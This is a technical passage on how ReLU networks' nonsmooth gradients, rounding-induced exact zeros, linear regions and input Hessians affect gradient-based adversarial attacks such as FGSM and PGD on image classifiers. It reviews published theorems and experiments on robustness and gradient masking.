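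The Clarke subdifferential extends the derivative to kinks. For a Lipschitz function at a point x, it is the convex hull of the limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching x. For ReLU at zero, these limits are 0 and 1, so the subdifferential is the interval [0, 1]. The library returns 0, which is one of the values in this interval.

For a whole network, the value automatic differentiation returns can fall outside the Clarke subdifferential. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, gives the example 2·ReLU(x) − ⅓·ReLU(−x). Its slope is 2 to the right of zero and ⅓ to the left, so its subdifferential at zero is [⅓, 2]. Automatic differentiation returns 0 there, so an attacker at zero would get no direction to follow, even though the function is strictly increasing.

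Clarke subdifferentials do not add up as derivatives do. At zero, 2·ReLU(x) has the subdifferential [0, 2] and −⅓·ReLU(−x) has [0, ⅓]. Adding these intervals gives [0, 7/3], which is larger than the correct interval, [⅓, 2]. The library can therefore return a valid value for each operation and still produce an invalid sum. The addition rule would be exact if both terms were Clarke regular, as convex functions such as ReLU are. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) points out that −ReLU is not regular, so one negative output weight is enough to lose the guarantee.

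In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (2020), Bolte and Pauwels therefore gave up on describing the right derivative at each point and asked for less. They call D a conservative field for f if it assigns a set of vectors to every x, subject to some technical conditions, and gives the right rates of change along paths. For any path x(t) that is absolutely continuous (roughly, one that can be recovered by integrating its velocity),

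d/dt f(x(t)) = v · x′(t) for every v in D(x(t)),

at almost every time t. A path that crosses a kink spends only an instant there, so a wrong vector at the kink does not matter. If the path runs along the kink instead, the error must be perpendicular to it. For example, the fourth program in the table, applied to x₁ in a two-dimensional input, returns (1, 0) wherever x₁ = 0. A path along that line moves in the direction (0, 1), and the product is 0, as it should be.

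Unlike Clarke subdifferentials, conservative fields obey the chain rule, so backpropagation through a ReLU network always returns an element of one. It follows that the returned vector equals the true gradient at almost every input. If ĝ is the gradient that software returns, it also follows that

f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ĝ(x + t(y − x)) · (y − x) dt.

The formula for the Taylor remainder R₁ in the previous section is an integral of this kind, so it holds for ReLU networks whatever derivative a library assigns to ReLU at zero. But an attack evaluates ĝ at only a few points, and any of those values can be wrong. The theory also assumes exact real arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

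### How often a ReLU receives exactly zero

A computer rounds every sum to the nearest number it can represent. Between 1 and 2, these numbers are about 0.001 apart in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart in 32-bit and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart in 64-bit. When positive and negative terms with magnitudes of about 1 to 2 nearly cancel, the computed sum can be exactly zero even though the true sum is not, so software can treat an input near a kink as if it were exactly on it.

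In *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a network on MNIST. The network had hidden layers of 2,000 and 128 neurons, and both copies used the same starting weights and batches of 128 images. One copy used ReLU′(0) = 0 and the other ReLU′(0) = 1. In exact arithmetic, with random starting weights and a random step size, the copies would stay identical with probability one. In 32-bit arithmetic, their weights diverged at iteration 65, when one first-layer neuron received an input of exactly zero. A repeat run with ReLU′(0) = 0 matched the original exactly, which rules out other sources of randomness.

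By then the network had evaluated about 17.7 million ReLUs (65 batches of 128 images, with 2,128 neurons per image). One event is weak evidence for a rate, but one in 18 million is roughly what we would expect from the spacing of 32-bit numbers.

Bertoin and colleagues then drew weights at random and checked whether the two choices of ReLU′(0) gave different weight gradients anywhere in a dataset. Boustany ran a similar test for max-pooling, which has a kink wherever two inputs tie for the largest. PyTorch passes the whole gradient to the first tied input, and Boustany compared this rule with splitting the gradient equally among the tied inputs. He used CIFAR-10 and 1,000 draws of the weights of VGG11, an image classifier with eight convolutional layers.

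| Precision | ReLU: weight draws affected | Max-pooling: weight draws affected | Max-pooling: batches affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | All | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | About 10% to 90%, depending on the setting | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | None | 0% | 0% |

A draw counts as affected if any batch is affected, which is why the 32-bit figures for max-pooling differ so much. Larger batches were affected more often, which is consistent with each image adding another chance of an exact tie or zero.

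The ReLU figures count any change in the gradient, however small. For max-pooling, Boustany had to separate real disagreements from rounding noise. On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with MNIST images and 32-bit arithmetic, the two rules never gave exactly the same weight gradient. In 98.78% of cases the difference was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, close to the limit of 32-bit precision. In the other 1.22%, the differences peaked around 10⁻³. The max-pooling columns in the table exclude differences below a cutoff. At 32 and 64 bits, Boustany set this cutoff at the largest variation he got from running the same program twice on a GPU that does not add numbers in a fixed order.

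The choice of derivative at a kink affects training less than first reported. Bertoin and colleagues found that ReLU′(0) = 0 beat ReLU′(0) = 1 by more than 10 percentage points of test accuracy on ImageNet, in two runs. According to Boustany, their 2023 erratum reported a considerably smaller effect on learning. Consistent with this, he found that giving the gradient to one tied input or splitting it made no difference to VGG11's accuracy. Training at 32 bits became unstable only when he exaggerated the difference between the two rules 10,000-fold, which nobody would do in practice.

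### Weight gradients and input gradients

All of these experiments used gradients with respect to the weights, but an evasion attack needs the gradient with respect to the input. The effect on the input gradient can be smaller or larger than on the weight gradient, depending on what causes the exact zero or tie.

If a neuron has a bias of zero and all the neurons feeding it are inactive throughout some region of inputs, its pre-activation is exactly zero everywhere in that region. The value used for ReLU′(0) then affects training, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's bias depends directly on it. It does not affect the input gradient, because backpropagation through the inactive neurons multiplies this neuron's contribution by zero.

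Ties in max-pooling can change the input gradient while leaving the weight gradient the same. In a patch of uniform colour, a convolutional filter produces the same value at neighbouring positions, and the pooling layer has to pick one. The weight gradient is the same for every choice because the pixels under the filter are identical at each position. The two tie-breaking rules therefore usually give weight gradients that differ only by rounding error, and no batch counted as affected at 64 bits. The input gradient, however, goes to different pixels depending on the position picked. The 64-bit result does not carry over to attacks, because higher precision does not break a tie between equal pixels.

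Such a tie can make an attack fail. Suppose the loss is −max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and all four inputs equal 0.5. To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower all of them. PyTorch's rule gives the gradient (−1, 0, 0, 0), so FGSM lowers only x₁ and the maximum stays at 0.5. If the gradient is instead split equally among the four inputs, FGSM lowers each by ε and the loss rises by ε. PGD succeeds under either rule if it has enough steps, because once x₁ is no longer tied for the largest, PyTorch's rule assigns the gradient to x₂.

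Black backgrounds cause a similar problem. If a first-layer filter has no bias and covers only black pixels, which have value 0, the input to its ReLU is exactly zero at any precision. The library returns a derivative of 0 there, so no gradient reaches pixels that are surrounded by black, and FGSM does not change them even if brightening them would change the prediction. The attacker's objective can also have a kink at the original image, as the distance between embeddings does. PyTorch's built-in norm returns a gradient of zero at that kink, but coding the distance as the square root of a sum of squares produces "not a number" because the chain rule multiplies infinity by zero.

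A random start almost certainly removes all three problems, because the noise moves the input off the kink. The measure-zero argument therefore applies much better to PGD with a random start than to FGSM or any other attack that starts at the original image.

After a random start, only accidental zeros from rounding remain. If one in 18 million ReLU evaluations gives such a zero, a 20-step PGD attack on the MNIST network has about a 0.2% chance of meeting one. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, evaluates about 9.6 million ReLUs per image, so at the same rate it would meet one in roughly every second gradient. "Almost never" is false for a network of that size, but the error affects one neuron among millions. The error also does not accumulate as it can in training, where every later update builds on the altered weights. An attack starts afresh for each image and takes perhaps a few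 dozen steps.

Rounding noise matters even less. An error of 10⁻⁷ in a component of the gradient can flip its sign only if the component is smaller than that in magnitude, and each flip reduces the predicted increase in the loss by at most 2ε × 10⁻⁷. With ε = 4/255, the total reduction over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image is less than 0.0005.

Exact zeros are thousands of times more common in 16-bit arithmetic, so it is worth repeating the gradient computation at higher precision there. An attacker can also rerun the attack with ReLU′(0) = 1 by replacing each ReLU(x) with ReLU(x) + s(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x), a formula from Bertoin and colleagues, with s = 1. This sets the derivative at zero to s and leaves the network's exact outputs unchanged.

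Wrong derivatives at kinks can make an attack fail when it could have succeeded, and someone testing a defence might mistake that failure for robustness. They cannot produce a false success, because the attacker confirms success by running the network on the altered input, which requires no derivative.

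## How far a ReLU gradient can be trusted

Even where software returns a ReLU network's true gradient, that gradient can change abruptly at the first kink an attacker's step crosses. How much this matters depends on how close the kinks are and how much the gradient changes at them.

### Linear regions and their borders

Within a linear region, the logits have constant gradients. The region ends where some neuron's weighted sum z reaches zero. Each z is an affine function of the input within the region, so each neuron contributes at most one flat border, and the region is a convex polytope.

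Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest border as the smallest value, over all neurons, of

|z| / ‖∇z‖.

For distances in the max norm, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of ∇z's components. In the two-input network used earlier, z is 1.5 for one neuron and 1.0 for the other at x = (1, 0.5). Both gradients have length √5, so the nearest border is 0.45 away in Euclidean distance. In the max norm it is 1/3 away, so FGSM with a budget of 0.2 stayed inside the region.

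When the input crosses a neuron's border, the gradient of the loss jumps by a multiple of ∇z that depends on how strongly the neuron's output affects the loss. Since ∇z is perpendicular to the border, only the slope across the border changes. If the neuron's output raises the loss, the slope in the direction of travel increases, and the attacker raises the loss by more than the gradient predicted. If the output lowers the loss, that slope decreases, and the loss rises by less than predicted or falls.

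Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, showed how to compute the distance from an input to the border of its linear region using only forward passes, and trained networks to increase it. They point out that a stable gradient does not imply robustness. A gradient that is both large and stable is close to ideal for an attacker.

The linear regions of normally trained networks are small. Croce and colleagues mapped them for networks with one hidden layer, including one with 1,024 neurons trained on MNIST, and judged them too small to yield a meaningful robustness guarantee. They then penalized region borders close to the training examples during training, which made the regions much larger. After this change, the nearest decision boundary was closer than the nearest region border for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset, so they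 could compute the smallest adversarial perturbation for those points exactly.

A rough calculation suggests that a region can be far smaller than a common perturbation budget. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons with random weights, and its input has 3,072 values, as a CIFAR-10 image does, each of typical size 1. If the weights are scaled so that each z is typically about 1 and each ∇z has length about 1, the smallest of the 10,000 values of |z| is typically around 0.0001. The nearest border is then about 0.0001 away in Euclidean distance and about 0.000003 away in the max norm, which is about one ten-thousandth of the usual budget of 8/255.

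### An FGSM step that lowers the loss

Suppose that the loss near an input x = 0 is

J(x) = x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1),

and that the budget is 0.3. The derivative at 0 exists and equals 1, so FGSM moves to x = 0.3 and the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.3. The actual loss there is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, lower than at the original input. In fact no permitted input has a lower loss. The maximum, 0.1, lies at the kink, where the slope changes from 1 to −2.

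PGD with a step size of 0.05 does better because it recomputes the gradient at each step. The table shows its iterates from x = 0, computed in exact arithmetic with the usual software convention that ReLU′(0) = 0.

| Step | x | Loss | Gradient returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0 | −2 |

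The run reaches the maximum at step 2 but cannot stay there, because the sign function turns any nonzero gradient into a full step. It keeps alternating between 0.10 and 0.15. With ReLU′(0) = 1, it would alternate between 0.05 and 0.10 instead, and rounding can have the same effect.

An attacker who returns the last point gets the maximum loss after an even number of steps and a loss of 0 after an odd number, so it is better to keep the best point visited. From a random start, the run ends up alternating between two points 0.05 apart, one on each side of the kink. The better of the two always has a loss of at least 0.067, and a step size of 0.01 raises this lower bound to 0.093.

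Training on FGSM examples alone can produce losses that rise and then fall within the budget in this way, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

### Why one gradient step fools random networks

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a ReLU network has an adversarial example inside the input's own linear region. One condition is that the region extends far enough for the linear function to change sign. Regions as small as those above will rarely meet it, yet FGSM fools many ReLU networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the networks' near-linearity. That explanation is consistent with tiny regions only if the network stays close to linear over distances much longer than one region.

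We start with an exactly linear function, f(x) = w·x, where x has d values of typical size 1 and w is a random vector of length 1. The input has length of about √d, but f(x) is typically only about 1 because the direction of w is unrelated to x. Moving x by slightly more than |f(x)|, against w if f(x) is positive or along w if it is negative, flips the sign of the output. That distance is typically about 2% of the input's length for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.3% for a 224 × 224 colour image.

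Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend this argument to functions that are only nearly linear. The error of the linear prediction for a step u is at most ‖u‖ times the largest change in the gradient within a distance ‖u‖ of x. One gradient step therefore flips the sign of f if the gradient changes by much less than its length at x over a distance of roughly |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. The gradient can jump within that distance if the jumps are small in total. By contrast, the gradient of the loss x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1) jumps from 1 to −2 at x = 0.1, a change three times its original length.

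In the network with 10,000 random neurons, a step of length 1 in a random direction crosses about 57 kinks, each of which switches a neuron on or off. If the output weights are ±1/√10,000, each switch changes the gradient by about 0.01. These changes point in unrelated directions, so together they change the gradient by only about 0.076, or 11% of its length of 0.71.

Several groups have turned this kind of estimate into theorems about networks with random Gaussian weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) requires only that the gradient stay long, not that it stay nearly constant. Within a small distance of the input point, few strongly active neurons can switch off. If each layer is much narrower than the one before, any large enough set of active neurons still gives a gradient of at least a fixed length. An attacker who takes very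 small steps therefore keeps making progress until the network's output changes sign.

A long gradient does not guarantee progress at a kink. The function x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1) has slope 1 below 0.1 and −2 above it, so gradient ascent gets stuck at 0.1. Daniely and Schacham do not discuss what happens when the attack's path reaches a kink. Their argument extends to the simplest case, where a single neuron is at its kink, because the other active neurons keep the gradient long whatever slope between 0 and 1 that neuron is given.

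In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step is enough for random networks with one hidden layer. For smooth activations, they argued that the input Hessian has a norm of roughly 1/√d, so the gradient hardly changes over distances well below √d. The Hessian of a ReLU network can't be used this way, so they directly bounded the difference between the gradients at two points.

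They first did this for a fine grid of points and then extended the bound to the points in between. The extension is easy for a smooth activation because the gradient is Lipschitz. A ReLU gradient can jump between neighbouring grid points however fine the grid is, so very short distances needed a separate argument. They also note that, for ReLU, the attacker could replace the gradient with the sum of the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight, which is a fixed direction that works for most inputs.

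Bartlett and colleagues proved a similar result for deeper ReLU networks. Their bound on the gradient's change adds a constant for the jumps to a term that grows with distance, like the bound with C in the discussion of Taylor remainders. They show that the constant shrinks as the layers get wider.

However, the proof requires enormous widths. It assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer and C = 1, any layer wider than two neurons must have more than 10^780. Constants in such proofs are seldom tight, but as stated, the theorem explains a mechanism without covering any network that anyone could build.

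The upper limits on width in these results raised the possibility that extremely wide networks are safer. Montanari and Wu (2023) ruled this out in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*. They showed that the network is nearly linear along the gradient direction, but did not prove this for other directions. The gradient direction depends on the same random weights as the network, which complicates the proof, so they fixed only the combinations of weights that determine f(x) and its gradient and treated the rest as fresh random numbers.

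The proof needs an activation that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, with a derivative that is continuous almost everywhere and does not grow too fast. Kinks matter little because the neurons' inputs are spread over a continuous range and few of them are close to a kink. For ReLU and one wide hidden layer, the limiting formula implies that a step of length 2.8, or 5% of the length of a CIFAR-sized input, flips the sign of the network's output with a probability of 99.5%.

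Results for convolutional networks still assume a smooth activation. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that one step succeeds with probability at least 95%, but their proof requires the activation to be twice continuously differentiable. They conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU. They also require σ′(r)² + σ′(−r)² to be at least some positive constant for every r. ReLU meets this condition because its slope is 1 at either r or −r. Tanh, though smooth, does not, because its slope approaches 0 in both directions.

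The table compares the conditions. Depth is fixed in every case, and d is the number of input values.

| Theorem | Network | Activation | Widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected | ReLU | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | Many tiny steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | ReLU | Above roughly d·log²d, below roughly exp(d^0.24) | One step |
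| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz derivative | Less than exponential in d | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | ReLU | Narrowest layer above a high power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Continuous, differentiable almost everywhere | All widths grow, with no upper limit | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | Twice continuously differentiable | No large increase from one layer to the next | One step |

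Depth matters because a very deep random ReLU network can be close to constant, and a constant function has no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the network can be close to constant when its depth grows polynomially with d.

### From random to trained networks

These proofs cover random networks, meaning networks before training. They no longer apply after training, because training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason.

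A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that some trained networks are at least vulnerable at similar distances. They trained networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, with each image vector rescaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 examples, gradient descent found an adversarial input a few units away. This does not show that the gradient stayed constant along the way, since gradient descent recomputes it at each step.

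The theorems that do cover trained networks make strong assumptions about the data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) assumes that the training data lie in a linear subspace. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights only by multiples of the training inputs, so the weights' components perpendicular to the subspace keep their random starting values. An attacker can exploit these components by moving the input perpendicular to the subspace. Montanari and Wu also cite a result for trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but it allows only about √d training examples, which would be about 55 of CIFAR-10's 50,000.

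Near-linearity does not hold after every kind of training. Bubeck and colleagues point to networks trained on FGSM examples, which resist a single gradient step fairly well but remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

### Checking the gradient's proposals against the loss

An attacker can use a trained network's gradient to choose a change to the input, then run the network to check whether the change helped. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) builds an attack on this idea for an adversary who may change only k pixels, but to any colour. These changes can be large, since a single pixel can move by a Euclidean distance of up to √3.

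The standard test for this threat, sparse-AutoAttack, combines three attacks. Two are versions of PGD that accept every step, and the third is a random search that ignores the gradient but keeps only changes that help. The new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search or GRS, combines the two approaches. It starts from k random pixels and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
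2. Estimate how much each unchanged pixel would help and how much each changed pixel contributes.
3. Swap some changed pixels for new ones, drawn at random with a preference for swaps that look good, and push each new pixel's colour channels to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign.
4. Run the network and keep the swap only if the loss improves.

On the loss x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1), the acceptance rule would reject FGSM's jump to x = 0.3. With steps of 0.05, it would accept the moves to 0.05 and 0.10 and reject the move to 0.15, so the attack would stay at the maximum, x = 0.10.

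To design the attack, the paper tests how well the gradient predicts the change in the margin (the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit) when a pixel is added, using 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. The correlation between predicted and true changes was 0.10 to 0.28 across nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to be robust to other kinds of attack, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. On two robust ImageNet networks, the most promising 0.1% of pixels were predicted to reduce the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

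The gradient's sign was more reliable. Each new pixel has eight extreme colours, and on those nine CIFAR-10 networks the sign gave the best one in 26–36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On the robust ImageNet networks, the gradient ranked pixels far better for removal than for addition (rank correlations of 0.63–0.65 versus 0.06–0.12).

In 17 of 18 main tests, GRS was at least as strong as the best single member of sparse-AutoAttack and either beat the full combination or came within one point of it. It was significantly stronger than the combination in eight tests and significantly weaker in one. It also needs less than half of the combination's maximum computation. Removing the acceptance rule, so that GRS kept every swap, let 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images survive the attack, a far larger effect than that of any other design choice.

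The theory behind GRS assumes that the margin is differentiable along each one-pixel change and that its gradient with respect to that pixel is Lipschitz with constant λ. The error of the linear prediction is then at most 3λ/2, which is the usual bound λδ²/2 with δ² = 3. ReLU networks meet this assumption only piecewise, and the paper does not estimate λ. It says that its bounds "explain the measurements rather than predict them", which seems fair.

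GRS itself does not depend on the assumption, because it checks each swap on the real network. A smooth activation would not make the linear prediction accurate. For the XCiT transformers tested, which use GELU, the correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet.

### Gradient direction along a PGD path

PGD does not check whether a step helped, so it relies on successive gradients agreeing reasonably well. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures this agreement in image classifiers trained by either ordinary supervised learning or reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning setup, the network samples a class, or half the time picks one at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. Training then makes rewarded choices more likely.

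They attacked both with 250 steps of PGD, using a step size of 0.3 and a Euclidean budget of 7. For a CIFAR-10 image, this budget allows a large change, typically about 32/255 per pixel value. The results below are for a six-layer convolutional network.

| CIFAR-10 measurement | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
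| Cosine between successive gradients | About 0.8 | About −0.2 |
| Gradient length during the attack | About 0.6 | About 0.1 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack's first component | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy on adversarial images made with the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

Two gradients have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If all 250 steps were aligned, they would cover a distance of 75, more than ten times the budget. If they were all mutually perpendicular, the run would end only 4.7 from its start. A negative cosine means successive steps partly cancel.

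The last two rows show that most of the apparent robustness is gradient masking, meaning that adversarial inputs exist but the gradients don't help the attacker find them. AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks whose first component adapts PGD's step size, reduces the gap between the networks from 51 points to about one. It probably ran with a smaller budget, since the supervised network did better under it than under plain PGD. Adversarial images made with the supervised network also fool the other network, so PGD was missing adversarial inputs.

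Zou and colleagues attribute the unstable gradients to the randomness of reinforcement learning, but they also trained those networks for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 100, and they did not separate the two effects. A negative cosine between successive gradients does not prove that the loss has a kink. With the loss x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1), the cosine is −1 once PGD starts stepping back and forth across the kink at x = 0.1, but the same would happen at a smooth maximum, because steps of fixed length overshoot that too.

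Their theory assumes that the loss is L-smooth throughout the budget. After τ steps of size α, the loss can then have risen by at most

α·(sum of the gradient lengths) + Lα²τ/2.

This bound doesn't hold for ReLU networks such as ResNet-18, which they also tested. If the gradient can jump by C, the bound needs an extra term of Cατ. Even for a smooth network, short gradients are less informative when their directions vary. Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.2 differ by 1.55 times that length. If they are one step apart, L must be large enough that the bound's second term is at least 77% of its first. With a cosine of 0.8, the figure is 32%.

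A second bound limits how far the margin can fall and uses only the distance between the start and end of the path. The margin must be Lipschitz but need not be smooth, so the bound also holds for ReLU networks.

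## The second derivatives of a ReLU network

A ReLU network's logits are affine within a linear region, so all the curvature in the two-input example came from softmax and the logarithm. A general formula for the Hessian separates this curvature from any curvature in the logits and shows what an attacker can learn from a ReLU network's second derivatives.

### Two sources of curvature

Let ℓ be the loss, z₁, …, z_K the logits of the K classes, and J the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. Let s be the vector with entries sₖ = ∂ℓ/∂zₖ. For cross-entropy, sₖ is pₖ − 1 if class k is the correct one and pₖ otherwise, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. By the chain rule, the input gradient is Jᵀs.

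Moving x changes this product in two ways. It changes the logits, and with them the slopes s. It also changes J, if the logits are themselves curved. The product rule gives one term for each:

H = JᵀAJ + Σₖ sₖ ∇²zₖ.

A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere.

In a ReLU network, ∇²zₖ is zero except on the kinks, so the sum is zero almost everywhere and H = JᵀAJ. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derived this formula and used it to decompose the Hessian of ResNet-50 for an ImageNet photograph in about four seconds.

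ReLU activations alone do not guarantee that the formula holds. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, point out that normalisation layers and products of activations can also give the logits nonzero second derivatives. Batch normalisation does not do this at test time, when it only rescales by fixed numbers. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, and attention multiplies activations together, so a transformer keeps the second term even if all its activation functions are ReLU.

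The sign of JᵀAJ follows from a short calculation. If the input moves in direction v, the logits change at rates u = Jv, and the curvature of the loss in that direction is

vᵀHv = uᵀAu = Σₖ pₖuₖ² − (Σₖ pₖuₖ)².

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) uses the same identity. The right-hand side is the variance of a random quantity that equals uₖ with probability pₖ. A variance is never negative, so H is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The loss curves upward in directions that change the logits of the likely classes at different rates.

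The rank of H is also at most K − 1. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so A maps the vector (1, …, 1) to zero and has rank K − 1. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) likewise replaces K with K − 1 when it predicts the rank of weight Hessians under cross-entropy. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, at most 9 of 3,072 independent directions have any curvature. Along the other 3,063, all the logits change by the same amount, so the loss stays constant until the image leaves its linear region.

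In the two-input example at x = (1, 0.5), the probabilities are 0.622 and 0.378, and their product is 0.235. A has rows (0.235, −0.235) and (−0.235, 0.235), and J has rows (2, −1) and (1, 2). JᵀAJ therefore has rows (0.235, −0.705) and (−0.705, 2.115), which is the same Hessian as before. Its eigenvalues are 2.35, in the direction (−1, 3), and 0, in the direction (3, 1). The gradient is also in the first direction. Moving along the second direction to (1.3, 0.6) raises both logits by 0.5 and leaves the loss at 0.47.

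The curvature depends on the objective the attacker chooses. The margin z₁ − z₂ equals x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 in this region, so its Hessian is zero. Many attacks use a margin of this kind, and a ReLU network gives them no second-order information. The probability of the wrong class is the sigmoid of z₂ − z₁, which curves upward when that probability is below one half and downward when it is above one half. The non-negative curvature is thus a property of cross-entropy, and the network contributes only first derivatives. *TASTE* (2026), a method for detecting unusual inputs, uses this to compute a classifier's second derivatives from the gradients of its logits and the softmax formula.

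### Confidence and the size of the Hessian

As the network becomes certain of one class, every entry of A approaches zero, and so does the curvature. The gradient also approaches zero if that class is correct, but not if it is wrong. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, measured the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian for networks that classified all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly. For a network trained in batches of 32, it was 3.4 on training images and 235 on test images. Based on the formula, the training value may be lower because a network is usually much more confident on images it has already fitted.

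The eigenvalue predicted robustness poorly. A copy of the network trained in batches of 512 had a smaller eigenvalue on test images (100) and a gradient less than half as long, but FGSM with ε = 0.02 reduced its test accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 31.2% for the first network. FGSM ignores the length of the gradient, and a step of 0.02 probably crosses many kinks that the Hessian at the starting point does not capture.

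Singla and colleagues proved that H is approximately rank one, with its leading eigenvector parallel to the gradient, if the network is confident and there are many classes. Their proof assumes that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. With 1,000 classes and a probability of 0.9 on the predicted one, the largest eigenvalue of A is about 0.09, which is about 900 times any other nonzero eigenvalue. With three classes and the same probability, it is only 2.7 times the other nonzero eigenvalue. Real classifiers seldom spread probability evenly, but if one other class has nearly all the remaining probability, the problem reduces to two classes and H is again approximately rank one.

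Singla and colleagues tested the consequence by computing which pixels mattered to ResNet-50's predictions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without the Hessian term. The results were nearly the same for confident predictions but differed for uncertain ones.

### The saddle-free claim

Yao and colleagues proved in 2018 that the input Hessian is positive semidefinite almost everywhere for cross-entropy classifiers with convolutional or fully connected layers, ReLU activations and, optionally, batch normalisation. They bounded its rank by the number of classes, K, although the tighter bound K − 1 also holds. They concluded that the search for an adversarial perturbation is a "saddle-free" problem almost everywhere, which they needed for a Hessian-based attack.

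For a smooth function, a saddle is a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The theorem excludes such points from the interior of a linear region because the loss is convex there, so any point with zero gradient is a minimum over the region. By the same reasoning, the loss has no strict local maximum inside a region, so any strict maximum that an attack finds must lie on a kink or at the edge of the permitted set. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) made this argument about maxima over the weights and noted that it does not make the loss convex.

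Saddles can still lie on the kinks. A ReLU network can exactly represent the function |y| − |x| of two inputs x and y, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function is linear within each quadrant, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and has no negative eigenvalue. But from the origin the function rises in both directions along the y-axis and falls in both directions along the x-axis, so the origin is a saddle for the purposes of optimisation.

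The same thing happens with the loss the theorem covers. Let the logits be z₁ = |x| and z₂ = |y|, with class 1 correct, so the loss is log(1 + exp(|y| − |x|)). Its Hessian away from the axes has eigenvalues 0 and 2p₁p₂, as the theorem requires. The loss is 0.69 at the origin, 0.51 at (±0.4, 0) and 0.91 at (0, ±0.4).

Adding "almost everywhere" does not fix the claim. A saddle is usually a single point, so even y² − x², the standard example of a saddle, has no saddles almost everywhere. The Hessian of y² − x² has a negative eigenvalue at every point, whereas all the downward curvature of |y| − |x| lies on the line x = 0, where the slope in x jumps from 1 to −1.

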